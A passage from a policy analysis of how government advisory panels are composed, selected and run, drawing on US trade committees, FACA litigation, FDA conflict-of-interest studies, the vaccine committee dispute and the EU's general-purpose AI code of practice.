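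An industry committee may agree for reasons other than its separation from other interests. The digital companies that welcomed a ban on data storage requirements in 2018 would probably have done so even with a consumer group on their committee. But the consumer group could have recorded its objection, and USTR and Congress would have received both views in the same report.

Separation can also hide conflicts within business. The 2004 agreement with Australia gave copyright owners control over temporary copies of their work, including those that computers make while handling data. American copyright law did not protect such brief copies. Public Knowledge, which campaigns for internet users, argued that the clause exposed internet providers and online music shops to lawsuits over routine activity. It blamed rights holders' influence over the advisory system. The committee's membership may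 not have produced the clause, since negotiators may have wanted it anyway. But some of the likely losers were companies, and an industry committee that included more of them might have raised the problem. Ten years later, the intellectual property committee still had no academics or public interest groups.

### The case for keeping outsiders off

One argument industry groups have made in defense of their committees is that other interests already have seats elsewhere in the system. This argument would be stronger if the committees were equally important, but Congress's audit office found in 2002 that most non-business members sat on a few policy committees that were less active than the technical ones. In 2009, a public health group had no health committee to join. Congressmen Chris Van Hollen and Lloyd Doggett introduced a bill that year to create one, but it did not pass.

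A second argument is that outsiders lack technical knowledge and would turn the committees into debating clubs. This is plausible for the brassiere rule but much less so for tobacco or drug patents, where public health researchers know a great deal that companies prefer not to disclose. Unions also know how factories work. The argument supports requiring expertise from every member, but not requiring that members come from industry.

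The objection about candour is harder to answer. In 2010 a chemical company warned that some industry experts would stop taking part if outsiders joined at the technical level, because the outsiders might reveal sensitive information. Outside members would be bound by the same confidentiality rules as everyone else, but a campaigner could still remember which argument a company is nervous about, and a company that expects to face that campaigner later may say less.

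Confidentiality is also a problem for the outsiders. A campaign group normally reports to its members and mobilises them, but it cannot use what it hears in a closed meeting for either purpose. Many groups also lack the money or staff to take part in an unpaid committee. In 2014 none of the policy committees had filled all its seats. A government that wants a balanced panel may therefore have to pay some members for their time as well as offer them seats.

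### What the courts have done

Outside groups have sued to enforce FACA's balance requirement, with their greatest success in 1999 in *Northwest Ecosystem Alliance v. Office of the United States Trade Representative*. Environmental groups challenged two trade committees, one on wood and one on paper, whose members all came from those industries. USTR argued that a committee was balanced if it broadly represented its sector.

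According to Simmons, the federal district court in western Washington disagreed for three reasons. FACA requires balance within each committee, so seats on a different committee could not make up for the absence of environmental representatives on these two. Members of the two committees received information that the public could not see. And the environment committee dealt with forest products only in passing. The court ordered USTR to make a good-faith effort to appoint at least one qualified environmental representative to each committee. The Washington Toxics Coalition later settled a similar case over the chemicals committee. These victories were modest, since one environmental seat on a committee of up to 50 does not change its majority, and Magraw's complaint about the chemicals committee came years after that settlement.

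In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, made further cases of this kind very difficult. CPATH had asked USTR to put a public health representative on each ITAC. When USTR did not answer, CPATH sued over six of the committees, including the digital committee's predecessor. In *Cpath v. Office of US Trade* (Smith, 2008), the court held that judges could not review whether the committees were balanced, because neither FACA nor the Trade Act gave them a standard to apply.

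The court reasoned that FACA requires balanced points of view without naming any. The Trade Act names some interests but requires them only "insofar as is practicable", and sets no test for when an appointment is practicable. Judge Smith adopted an earlier judge's remark that the relevant points of view are "virtually infinite", which makes choosing among them a political decision. He called the holding narrow and accepted that more specific regulations might make balance reviewable elsewhere, but its effect on the ITACs was broad. The court that ruled for the environmental groups in 1999 is in the Ninth Circuit and must now follow this decision.

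Federal appeals courts in other parts of the country disagree about whether to review a panel's balance. *The Justiciability of Fair Balance under the Federal Advisory Committee Act* (Walters, 2012) found two that would and two where such claims generally failed at the start. Even the courts willing to hear these claims usually deferred to the agency. In one such case, mine operators objected to a panel of scientists studying diesel fumes in mines. The court considered the complaint but rejected it because it held that scientific review did not need representatives of mine management.

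Specific membership rules can allow courts to review a panel's balance, at least in principle. The Bureau of Land Management, which looks after federal land, has regional councils whose members must come from three groups: commercial and other land users, such as ranchers, loggers and energy companies; environmental, historical, wild horse and other organisations; and a third group that includes elected officials, tribes, academics and members of the public. An appeals court found in 2004 that it could review the balance of these councils, partly because the regulations were so detailed. Walters points out the awkward consequence that agencies expose themselves to lawsuits by writing clear rules and can avoid them by keeping the rules vague.

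Walters proposes that judges review a panel's records to see whether its members considered the main points of view on the question before them, instead of counting seats. Courts already do something similar when they check whether an agency has responded to serious public comments on a new regulation. Walters argues that FACA's wording allows this, since members can "represent" a view by setting it out fairly as well as by holding it. On his account, a committee made up entirely of consumer campaigners like Ralph Nader could be balanced if it took the other side's arguments seriously.

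This proposal would catch a panel that ignored an obvious objection, or one that gave an opponent a seat but kept that person out of the discussion. But a company representative who summarises the unions' case has no reason to look for evidence that supports it, as a union representative would, so even a fair summary may leave out the fact that would have changed the official's mind. The proposal would also be hard to use against the ITACs, because a group shut out of their closed meetings would not know what the members had failed to discuss.

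### The designs available

A designer can copy one of four existing arrangements, or combine them.

| Design | Example | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate panel for each interest | The ITACs and the labour committee | Members can speak frankly and in technical detail. | Nobody has to answer the other side, so officials or legislators must settle the conflict later. |
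| An industry panel with a few outside seats | The forest products committees after the 1999 ruling | An outsider sees the same papers as the companies. | One or two people face dozens, and they cannot tell their supporters what they learn. |
| A mixed panel with fixed categories | The federal land councils | Opponents hear and answer each other, and a court may be able to check the membership. | Companies may be less candid, and the categories can leave out people who matter. |
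| An independent panel with non-voting industry members | The tobacco committee described below | Officials get the industry's facts without giving it a vote on the advice. | The industry has less reason to accept the result. |

Congress used the last design for the Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee in 2009. Its nine voting members are seven health professionals, a government employee and a member of the public. Two representatives of cigarette makers and one of tobacco growers take part without a vote. Altria, the parent of Philip Morris USA, still protested that four of the voting members had conflicts of interest, and two other tobacco companies sued in 2011. But tobacco companies were unlikely to welcome strict advice from any panel, and the harm from giving them votes would have outweighed the benefit of their goodwill.

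A government can also keep the panels separate and have them answer each other. Simmons proposes that USTR post the ITACs' minutes and recommendations on the secure website that advisers on the other committees already use. Under that system, environmental groups could have answered the REACH recommendation as soon as it arrived. The change would cost almost nothing, and the companies could go on meeting as they do now, though they might write blander minutes. It would not help groups with no seat on any committee.

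USTR instead announced a separate Public Interest Trade Advisory Committee in February 2014. Simmons objected that its members still could not see the industry committees' advice, and that campaign groups were already leaving seats empty elsewhere. The committee is not among the system's five policy committees today.

The right design depends on who would lose from bad advice. Garment makers can discuss the brassiere rule among themselves, since few other people have the knowledge or a reason to object. But on drug data, generic makers know the subject as well as the brand-name companies do, and patients pay more if the protection lasts too long. On such questions, the government should seat the likely losers with the companies, or at least send them the companies' advice while there is still time to reply. A panel that handles both kinds of question can meet as a whole for the contested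 ones and leave the technical drafting to a subcommittee of industry members, provided the full panel sees the draft before officials do.

Whichever arrangement the government chooses, it should name the interests that must have seats and the minimum number for each. Because "points of view" was left undefined, one administration was able to give the top trade committee a non-corporate majority, and the next could reverse that without breaking any rule. Walters warns that naming categories invites lawsuits, and someone will always complain of being left out. But an excluded group could then cite a specific requirement, which CPATH could not do in 2008.

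## Selecting members and handling conflicts of interest

In the United States, once the government has decided which interests belong on a panel, an official at the agency that wants the advice usually chooses the members. The agency also decides how closely to examine candidates' finances and when members have to leave. Officials can misuse these powers. One who is close to an industry can appoint experts whom the industry pays, and one who dislikes the experts' advice can accuse them of taking industry money and replace them with allies.

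### Why a member's label matters

Members of American panels are either representatives, who speak for a company, union or other group and are expected to be biased, or independent experts, who give their own judgment. In 1962 Congress created the legal category of "special government employee" for outside experts, who may work for the government for up to 130 days a year.

The criminal law on conflicts of interest covers the experts but not the representatives. GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004), a report from Congress's audit office, describes the rule and its two main exceptions. An expert may not take part in a matter that focuses on specific people or an identifiable class of people if it would directly and predictably affect her finances or those of her spouse, minor children or business partner. However, she may advise on a matter that affects her employer if it affects the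 rest of the industry in the same way, although this exemption does not cover her own shares in the company. The appointing official can also grant a waiver after deciding that the panel's need for her outweighs the conflict, or that the conflict is insignificant.

Suppose a toxicologist works for a pesticide maker but owns none of its shares. She could advise on a residue limit that affects every maker alike, but she would need a waiver to advise on her employer's own product. If the agency appointed her as a representative instead, none of these rules would apply and nobody would have to review her finances. That is reasonable if she is there to argue the industry's case, but not if the agency presents her advice as independent.

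GAO found that the departments of Agriculture, Energy and Interior were using the representative label for independent experts. They appointed all or nearly all their panel members as representatives, including scientists whom they asked for their best judgment. The charter of Agriculture's panel on microbes in food called for impartial scientific advice, yet every member was a representative. Some scientists officially represented a field such as biology or toxicology, although a field, unlike a company, has no stake in a decision. The three departments had 30 other scientific panels, with about 750 members. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and NASA appointed the experts on similar panels as special government employees and checked them for conflicts of interest.

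GAO showed that the departments had not looked for conflicts of interest among these members. It did not judge whether any member had one, so its finding does not show that their advice was biased.

Officials told GAO that the practice was long-standing. GAO partly blamed 1982 guidance from the Office of Government Ethics, which allowed representatives to speak for "any other recognizable group of persons". The ethics office replied that agencies were disregarding its guidance, not misreading it. Its own staff had worried in 2002 that some agencies classified members as representatives to spare them the financial disclosure forms. Both explanations may be right, since vague guidance makes evasion easier to defend.

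In twelve recommendations, GAO asked the government's central offices to clarify who counts as a representative, tell agencies what to find out about candidates' views, and make selection more open. Four years later, GAO's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2008) reported that the central offices had clarified the representative label, but appointment data suggested that some agencies were still misusing it. The General Services Administration, which oversees advisory panels, had issued no guidance on balance because it had limited power to enforce it. GAO suggested that Congress write the remedies into FACA. The House passed a bill to amend FACA that year, but the Senate did not.

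*Twisted Advice* (Stade 2009), a report for the health advocacy group Center for Science in the Public Interest, found that several scientific panels had kept the same members and only changed their label from representative to special government employee. The new label brings members under the conflict-of-interest law, but this helps only if someone then reviews their finances. The report also found that many scientific panels had issued no waivers to explain why they needed members with conflicts.

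Her most telling example is the National Organic Standards Board, which advises the Department of Agriculture on what organic food may contain. The board has seats for consumers, environmentalists, farmers, retailers and scientists, among others. The department gave a consumer seat to an employee of the food company General Mills, who resigned it after consumer groups objected. She then took a seat reserved for scientists, and the consumer seat went to a former General Mills employee who worked for a large farm. Reserving seats for particular interests therefore achieves little if officials alone decide who represents them.

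Stade's complaint about a panel on wind turbines and wildlife is less convincing. She argued that the panel needed independent scientists because its charter asked for "scientific tools and procedures". But the panel also advised on how to avoid harming wildlife, which involves trade-offs as well as science, and it had five members from environmental groups and seven from the wind industry. A panel that advises on both science and trade-offs can reasonably include both independent scientists and representatives of interest groups, provided that the public can tell which role each member has.

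### From nomination to removal

Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's 2018 manual, companies can nominate people for the ITACs, or people can nominate themselves, with a letter and a CV that show they know the sector and its trade. Officials may look for more candidates if the applicants leave a gap. This helps them find small firms that missed the notice, but it also lets them pass over awkward applicants for people they already know. To make it harder to pass over applicants this way, GAO suggested inviting nominations from the public and, for controversial panels, letting the public comment on the proposed members.

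An office at Commerce then checks that each candidate is eligible. Officials from Commerce and USTR, including the one who will run the committee, review the eligible candidates. The official who will run the committee knows best what expertise it lacks, but also has the most to gain from agreeable members.

Officials can balance only the viewpoints they know about. Of the nine departments and agencies that GAO studied, only the EPA consistently collected enough information to assess its experts' views and used it to balance its panels. But asking about views can become a test of political loyalty, and GAO noted that some members and candidates had reported being asked about their politics. A fair screener asks every candidate the same questions about the panel's subject, including what they have said about it in public, and asks nothing about party politics.

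Panel members can be biased without having a financial conflict. *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a National Academies chapter on the drug committees, distinguishes financial conflicts from "intellectual bias", in which a member is already too convinced of a position. For example, a scientist with no financial tie to a chemical's maker may have argued for twenty years that the chemical is safe. Excluding everyone with a firm opinion would remove many of the people who know most, so it is better to also seat someone equally informed who disagrees.

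Experts also file a confidential yearly form that lists their sources of income and their assets. The standard form does not ask for amounts, so a company that paid an expert a few hundred dollars looks the same as one that provided most of her income. Consultants and lawyers who want to join an ITAC must tell officials about clients with an interest in its work. Fellow members see this information only in aggregate, and the public does not see it.

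The Secretary of Commerce and the US Trade Representative appoint ITAC members jointly, but this is a weak check because both answer to the same President. Members' terms normally end when the committee's charter does, so an administration can then replace most of a committee without dismissing anyone. Staggered terms would make this harder.

Members also serve "at the pleasure" of the two officials, who can remove them at any time. Some departures are routine. For example, a member who changes jobs must report it so that officials can decide whether she still fits. But a member who could lose her seat for an unwelcome opinion has a reason to keep quiet. A government can protect members by giving them fixed terms and allowing removal only for a stated cause, such as hiding a conflict of interest. Officials may then have to keep a member who contributes nothing.

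### Whether financial ties sway advice

The best measurements of how members' financial ties relate to their votes come from committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These committees vote on specific drugs and publish transcripts, so researchers can compare members with and without ties at the same meeting.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) studied 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a tie to a company, but members stepped aside in only about 1% of cases. To measure how these ties affected votes, the study used one yes-or-no question about a drug from each suitable meeting and excluded unanimous votes, which cannot reveal a difference between members.

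| Member's tie | Meetings compared | Chance of voting for the drug, relative to members without that tie | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the drug's maker or a competitor | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |
| To a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| To the drug's maker | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |

A ratio of 1.10 means that if 50 of 100 members without ties favoured a drug, 55 of 100 members with ties would. The result for ties to the drug's own maker is too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

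The result for competitors is odd, because a consultant to a rival company should have less reason to favour the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may reflect a generally favourable attitude to the industry, in which case the money need not have changed anyone's mind. They also suggest that the FDA may have screened out the members with the most serious ties to the drug's maker.

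The researchers then recounted the votes without the members who had ties. The result became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but the winning side never changed. In 2005, however, after the study period, a panel reviewing three painkillers would have recommended taking two of them off the market if the members with conflicts had not voted. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts.

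*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger sample of 1,379 committee members. According to The Milbank Quarterly, which published the study, it covered almost 16,000 votes at about 380 meetings over 15 years. Members whose only financial tie was to the drug's maker were more likely to vote in its favour, but members with ties to several companies showed no such bias. This may help explain the unclear result for makers in the earlier study, which did not separate members tied only to the maker from those also tied to its rivals.

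One plausible reason for the difference is that a consultant with several clients depends less on any one of them. Another is that every company wants to hire the leading experts, whose opinions vary. Neither study can settle this, because companies choose whom to pay and may choose people who already like their products.

Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported on later research that found the ties had little effect on the outcome of votes. This is compatible with Pham-Kanter's result, since a bias can move some votes without changing the majority. The FDA also makes the final decision, and *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that it usually followed its advisers from 2010 to 2021. When they disagreed, the agency was more often the one that favoured approval,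 so stricter panels would not always have produced stricter decisions.

Excluding everyone with a tie can also leave a panel without the expertise it needs. One committee reviewed the heart risks of a diabetes drug without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict. In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to cut the share of advisers with waived conflicts by a quarter over five years, but later relaxed the rules. Still, the FDA could probably have found more experts without ties if it had tried harder, since Lurie and colleagues found that seven of the 16 committees had kept the rate of disclosed ties at or below 20%.

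Members who are supposed to speak for the public can also have ties to industry. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 FDA committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from a drug company. At 11% of the meetings, the money came from the company whose drug was under review. Representatives often did not disclose their links to these groups at the meeting. The section of the FDA's form that covers such links makes up about 2% of the form and doesn't mention them explicitly.

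Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these links changed any votes, and a patient group may take a company's money and still criticise its prices. But a panel designer who adds a consumer seat to counterbalance industry should ask who funds the consumer group.

### What this means for trade and technology panels

Trade committees do not offer the same kind of evidence, because they usually write a joint report instead of voting on one company's product. Officials should also expect a stronger bias from ITAC members than from drug advisers, because an ITAC member's financial tie is usually a salary rather than a consulting fee.

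The drug studies are more relevant to the independent seats on a technology panel. A professor might consult for one AI developer, own shares in it, or run a laboratory that depends on its grants. Pham-Kanter's result suggests that officials should ask whether a candidate has any industry ties and, if so, whether they are all to one company.

Ties to several companies are less reassuring on a technology panel than on a drug panel. A drug vote helps one company and may hurt its rivals, so a member with clients on both sides has some reason to be neutral. But if AI developers all oppose a rule that makes them pay for outside safety tests, a professor who consults for five of them has five clients who want the same answer, and she should sit out that discussion.

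### When a government packs the panel

Agencies can also use conflict-of-interest rules to remove unwelcome experts. In 2017 the EPA barred scientists from serving on its panels while they held its research grants, saying that members should be independent of the agency. But the rule excluded many of the academics who knew most about pollution and left industry employees eligible, so it was likely to shift the panels towards industry. Federal courts rejected the policy in 2020, mainly because the agency had not adequately explained it.

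The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 of its members, citing their financial ties to drug companies, and appointed replacements. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued.

District Judge Brian Murphy ruled on 16 March 2026 that Kennedy had violated FACA's balance requirement and chosen "distinctly unqualified" people, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026). Murphy blocked 13 of the appointees from serving and set aside votes by the new committee, including one that weakened the recommendation for hepatitis B vaccine in newborns. He also blocked a CDC decision to recommend fewer routine childhood vaccines.

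The vaccine committee is supposed to consist of experts on vaccines and immunisation, which gave Murphy a more specific standard to apply than the judges had in the 2008 trade committee case. The vaccine case has not settled whether such a requirement makes packing easier to challenge.

The administration appealed only the block on the 13 appointments. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, Chief Judge David Barron of the federal appeals court in Boston said that Murphy's order did not explain why blocking them was legally justified. The government's lawyer argued that the order had stopped the committee from working, because any new appointments might end up in court too. Later that month the appeal was still pending and the health department was seeking new nominees, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers as Lawsuit Challenging Previous Panel Members Drags* in tdefender, a campaign newsletter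 with a stake in the case. The committee had not met since December 2025.

A lawsuit can stop a government from using a badly chosen panel, but replacing the panel takes time. This delay affects patients, because most private insurers do not have to cover a vaccine in full until the committee recommends it. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* described a man with asthma who had to pay $40 for a new flu vaccine. If a recommendation slips from December 2026 to January 2027, the duty to cover the vaccine could start in January 2029 instead of January 2028.

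Kennedy's concern about financial ties had some basis, since the drug studies show that some ties are associated with biased votes. But those studies support reviewing each member's ties and removing her from the decisions they affect, not dismissing a whole committee. A member without industry money may also lack the necessary expertise.

### Ways to choose members

Agency choice is the usual method in the United States, but a government can give part of the decision to someone else.

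| Method | What speaks for it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agency chooses | Officials know what advice they need and can fill gaps quickly. | They can pick allies of the industry or of the administration. |
| Constituencies nominate | Each group decides who can speak for it, so officials cannot invent a consumer representative. | Someone must decide which groups count, and companies may fund them. |
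| An outside academy chooses | Scientists judge expertise at some distance from the agency. | They may favour people they know and share their profession's blind spots. |
| Lot from a qualified pool | Neither officials nor companies can arrange a seat for a particular person. | Whoever defines the pool can bias it, and a small panel may be lopsided by chance. |

A panel drawn by lot can be lopsided by chance. If a large pool is evenly divided between two views, about one in nine ten-member panels will have at least eight members from the same side. The organisers can avoid this by dividing the pool by viewpoint or type of experience and drawing a fixed number from each group. But they then have to decide how to classify people, which gives them back some of the influence that the lot was meant to remove.

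The best way to select members depends on the kind of seat. Constituencies should nominate their own representatives, because a union or a consumer group knows who speaks for it better than an official does. The agency can ask each constituency for two or three names and choose among them to get a workable mix of skills. It should require every nominating group to disclose its funders, and reject groups that depend on money from the companies they are supposed to oppose.

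An outside academy can assemble a pool of qualified independent experts, and the agency can check their finances. If there are many candidates, choosing at random within each field prevents officials from picking the most agreeable ones. A narrow technical field may have only three or four candidates, several of whom have ties to the companies concerned. The agency then has to choose openly, publish its reasons for any conflict-of-interest waiver, and let the experts with ties answer questions but not vote on matters that affect their clients.

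## Running the consultation: timing, evidence and secrecy

Panel members can advise only on what officials show them, in the time officials allow. In 2018 the digital trade committee gave no opinion on Mexico's purchasing commitments because nobody had shown it the annexes. The executives on the committee would probably have had a lot to say if they had seen the annexes.

The fullest evidence on how procedure affects advice comes from *International Trade* (2002), a study of the whole American trade advisory system by GAO, Congress's auditor. GAO sent a questionnaire to 720 of the 735 members and received 515 usable replies (72%). It also conducted 168 interviews, mostly with negotiators, other officials and committee members, and read three years of agendas and minutes. Members of the technical committees replied more often (78%) than members of the policy committees (55%), so GAO did not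 treat the answers as representative of all members. The survey measured what members thought of the process, not whether their advice improved any trade agreement.

### What the trade advisers reported

Members liked the meetings much more than what happened afterwards.

| Aspect of the committee's work | Members satisfied |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the officials who brief the committee | 85% |
| Chance to question officials at meetings | 84% |
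| Chance for members who disagree to speak | 79% |
| Chance to give advice at meetings | 70% |
| Attention the government pays to the committee's issues | 45% |
| The government's response to the committee's advice | 39% |
| Time the government takes to appoint new members | 16% |

Committee members valued the access enough to pay for their own travel. Just over half lived outside Washington, and one from Chicago paid $1,600 for a flight at short notice. Of the 27 USTR negotiators whom GAO interviewed, 18 said they had received useful advice from the committees. One committee had helped to define "international standards" for a World Trade Organization agreement and to win foreign support for the American proposal.

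The most common complaint was that officials asked for advice too late. Only 25% of respondents thought the government largely timed its requests so that negotiators could use the advice, while 30% thought it did so to little or no extent. Several members said negotiators tended to bring the committee a finished agreement and ask what it thought. The Clinton administration announced trade talks with Singapore without consulting the committees, and at first planned to finish the talks in six weeks. It also completed an agreement with Jordan during a 16-month period in which the President's committee never met, although staff who assisted its members attended some briefings. The Jordan agreement was the first American trade agreement to include labour and environmental provisions in its text, so it was a natural subject for a committee that advises on overall policy.

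Consulting industry late limits the advice officials get. Before trade talks begin, a manufacturer can tell them which foreign rule most reduces its sales. Once the text is nearly final, the manufacturer can only support or oppose the deal, and it will usually support one that gives it something.

Members also had too little time to talk. Meetings lasted three to five hours, and officials' briefings filled much of that time. About 42% of respondents said their committee spent too little time giving advice, and 43% said it spent too little time discussing the issues. Between meetings, officials sent requests by fax and email and gave members an average of seven and a half days to answer. Short deadlines favour companies that already employ trade lawyers in Washington. One chairman, who was generally happy with the system, was outraged when USTR emailed every adviser a position paper on one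 of his committee's main concerns, gave them two days to respond, and then presented the proposal to other countries.

At the time, members could read confidential texts only in secure rooms in Washington. During negotiations with Chile, officials put a draft in the reading room just before a holiday, and members of one committee felt they had not had a chance to study it. Eight to ten of them, mostly lawyers, then went through it line by line and gave USTR numerous changes, which it presented to the Chileans. This is the closest GAO's study comes to a before-and-after comparison, and the members had much more to offer once they had read the text properly.

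Some negotiators did not attend. Two of the officials who ran committees had never met the USTR staff member assigned to them, and one said that nobody from USTR had come to the last five meetings. As a result, one negotiator proposed to phase out the tariff on a product as slowly as possible, without knowing that the industry committee wanted it gone sooner because many American producers had become importers. In another case, USTR did not tell a committee about an effort to cut tariffs in central and eastern Europe, and the final package left out that committee's industry.

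The negotiators also had complaints. Seven of the 27 preferred to get advice elsewhere because they found the committees too slow, or too broad to help with a specific dispute. On average, the committees had filled only half their seats, and only about half of those members came to meetings. A negotiator with a narrow question may well do better to call a few companies. But nobody keeps a central record of such calls, and a rival company that would have disputed the answer never hears it.

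The agencies fixed some of these problems. *International Trade* (Yager 2009), testimony to Congress by the GAO official responsible for the study, reported that they had put confidential texts on a secure website and started a monthly call with committee chairs. When GAO interviewed the chairs again in 2007, the chairs said the website was very useful, but some still said that officials told them about decisions the government had already made instead of asking for advice. A website gives members more time to read a document, but that doesn't help them influence a decision if officials post the document after making it.

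A government that wants useful advice should therefore ask panel members what the problem is and which options they see before officials have a preferred answer, and later ask them to comment on a draft. The U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* already requires the President to seek advice on negotiating objectives before talks start, "to the maximum extent feasible", but GAO found that the agencies had written no guidelines to put this into practice. A fixed minimum, such as three weeks to review the full text, would be easier to enforce than a duty to consult as early as feasible.

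### When officials set advice aside

Under the same law, USTR is not bound by the committees' advice but must inform them of "significant departures" from it. It must also make information about the advice available to the members of Congress who follow trade negotiations. The law does not define "significant", set a deadline or require officials to give reasons.

Officials often neglected this duty. In GAO's survey, 41% of respondents said officials told them about departures less than half the time, and only 22% said officials always or almost always did. One official said committee letters went up the chain and into a "black hole". Commerce denied that this was typical and said it often sent empty replies because the government had not yet settled its policy. That is a fair reason for a brief first reply, but it does not explain why officials failed to send a proper one later.

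Part of the trouble was that members gave most of their advice aloud and often disagreed with one another. An official who hears several conflicting opinions may not know which of them he has rejected. For this reason, the U.S. Department of Commerce's manual encourages committees to write their advice down. The Department of Agriculture began sending senior officials a summary of its committees' resolutions, which at least ensured that someone with authority saw them.

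Explanations help officials as well as members. When negotiators widened the encryption exemptions that the digital committee had warned about, a written reason would have shown whether they thought the committee was wrong or had traded the point for something else. The committee could then have corrected any misunderstanding of its warning or, if the point had been traded, moved on to another issue.

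The simplest way to enforce the duty is to number the recommendations and require the government to say in writing whether it accepts each one and why. If a reason would reveal a bargaining position, officials could give it after the talks end. This would take staff time, and some answers would be evasive, but even an evasive written answer is easier to challenge than no answer.

### How the trade committees keep secrets

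About 80% of the trade committees' meetings from 1999 to 2001 were closed to the public, according to GAO. Until 1996, USTR closed all committee meetings in advance, two years at a time. A federal court then ruled that this blanket closure was inconsistent with the Trade Act, and USTR has since decided case by case whether to close meetings.

Under the 2018 manual, the official who runs a committee asks USTR at least 15 days beforehand to close a meeting, and lists the topics. If USTR agrees, the meeting needs no public notice, but its agenda is fixed. Officials can also close only part of a meeting. After a closed meeting, the public can ask for a summary that gives the attendance and the subjects on which the committee advised, but not the advice itself.

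Members cannot send a deputy to a meeting. They can read trade texts on the secure website but may not download or print them, and USTR monitors which documents they open. They may see classified papers only in a government building.

These limits are a problem because panel members often depend on colleagues for the relevant knowledge. A company's head of trade policy may need to ask its engineers whether they could accept a particular clause, but the manual lets her ask only broad, hypothetical questions that avoid specifics. For example, she can ask what they think of governments demanding source code, but not whether a certain exception in the draft would cover their product. USTR then receives a vaguer answer than it needed. The law tells officials to write confidentiality rules that allow "meaningful consultations" with the people affected, as far as feasible, but a hypothetical question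 cannot be as useful as the actual clause.

Secrecy is well justified in trade talks because the government is bargaining with an opponent. A foreign negotiator who learned of an American fall-back offer would wait for it. Most domestic regulation involves no such opponent. If a ministry wants advice on how soon chemical plants should report accidents, no foreign government gains from reading the discussion. The ministry may still need to protect trade secrets, or details that would help someone attack a plant, but it can do so by closing only that agenda item to the public.

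### Competitors in the same room

Closed meetings between rival companies also create a risk of collusion. Companies that discuss production costs with an official present can use what they learn to fix prices after the official leaves. The manual warns members that sitting on a committee does not exempt them from antitrust law, which bans agreements to fix prices or divide markets. It adds that membership creates no special legal risk either. It tells members to take questions to the office that manages the committees, which consults a government lawyer.

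The manual's rules on confidential information offer better protection. A company can send sensitive figures, such as its labour costs or production capacity, to the government instead of the committee. If the figures are trade secrets, officials are not allowed to pass them to other members. They can share a combined figure if nobody could trace it to a particular company.

Combining figures keeps each company's figure secret only if enough companies contribute. If there are two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's, and if there are three, any two can share their figures to work out the third's. In an industry with only a handful of firms, officials may therefore have to see the individual figures and give the panel only a conclusion, such as whether most plants could meet a deadline.

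A government lawyer should also attend any closed meeting where competitors might discuss costs, prices or plans for future products. The lawyer can stop such a discussion during the meeting, but can't prevent it from continuing elsewhere afterwards.

### What openness does to a debate

The best-known evidence on the effects of publishing a committee's debates comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Most members had not known that staff kept word-for-word transcripts. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that it had transcripts going back to 1976, and it began publishing each one about five years after the meeting. Researchers could then compare the committee's debates before and after members knew that the public would read them.

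In a 2008 article in *The Economic Journal*, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. In 2018 Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software that sorts speech by topic to look for benefits as well as harms. They compared newcomers with experienced members, reasoning that newcomers have more of a reputation to build and so should react more strongly to publicity. They found that newcomers prepared more carefully but also conformed more. Newcomers' remarks began to influence what others discussed more than before, which suggested that the better preparation outweighed the conformity.

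These studies draw on a single change at one committee. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, was also gaining prestige in those years, and members may have deferred to him for that reason. The comparison with experienced members only partly addresses this problem, because newcomers may have been more in awe of him.

The effects appeared even though the public had to wait five years to read the transcripts. A delay that long protects the government's plans, because an old negotiating position is usually useless, but it gives less protection to speakers who expect to still be in the same career when the transcripts are released.

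Unlike central bankers, company representatives on a panel have no vote on the policy, and they usually arrive with a position that their employer has approved. Publishing what they say therefore reduces spontaneity less than it does among central bankers. But it may discourage admissions against a company's interest, such as that a safety measure would be cheap. An employee is unlikely to make such an admission if her employer's rivals, customers and shareholders will read it.

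The panel should therefore publish positions and evidence promptly and keep some of the questioning private. If a company claims that a rule would cost a billion dollars, outsiders should see the claim and the calculation while there is still time to dispute them. An official can then ask in a closed session which parts of the rule the company already follows. The panel should publish a summary of that session that omits names, so that outsiders can rebut any false claims the company made in private.

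### How Europe wrote its code for general-purpose AI

The European Union tried a much more open procedure in 2024 and 2025, when it wrote a code of practice for companies that build general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can do many different tasks. The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for their makers, whom it calls providers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that lawmakers added general-purpose AI late in the legislative process and left these duties rather vague. The code was meant to supply the detail. Companies could choose whether to sign it, and those that did could use it to show that they complied with the Act.

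The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, rather than the companies, to draft the EU AI Code of Practice and lead four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and universities were involved, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025). They commented on each draft in writing and took part in plenary sessions and workshops, and the experts then wrote the next draft.

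| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | The Commission appoints the experts, and the first plenary meets. |
| November 2024 | The experts publish the first draft. |
| December 2024 | They publish the second draft. |
| March 2025 | They publish the third draft. |
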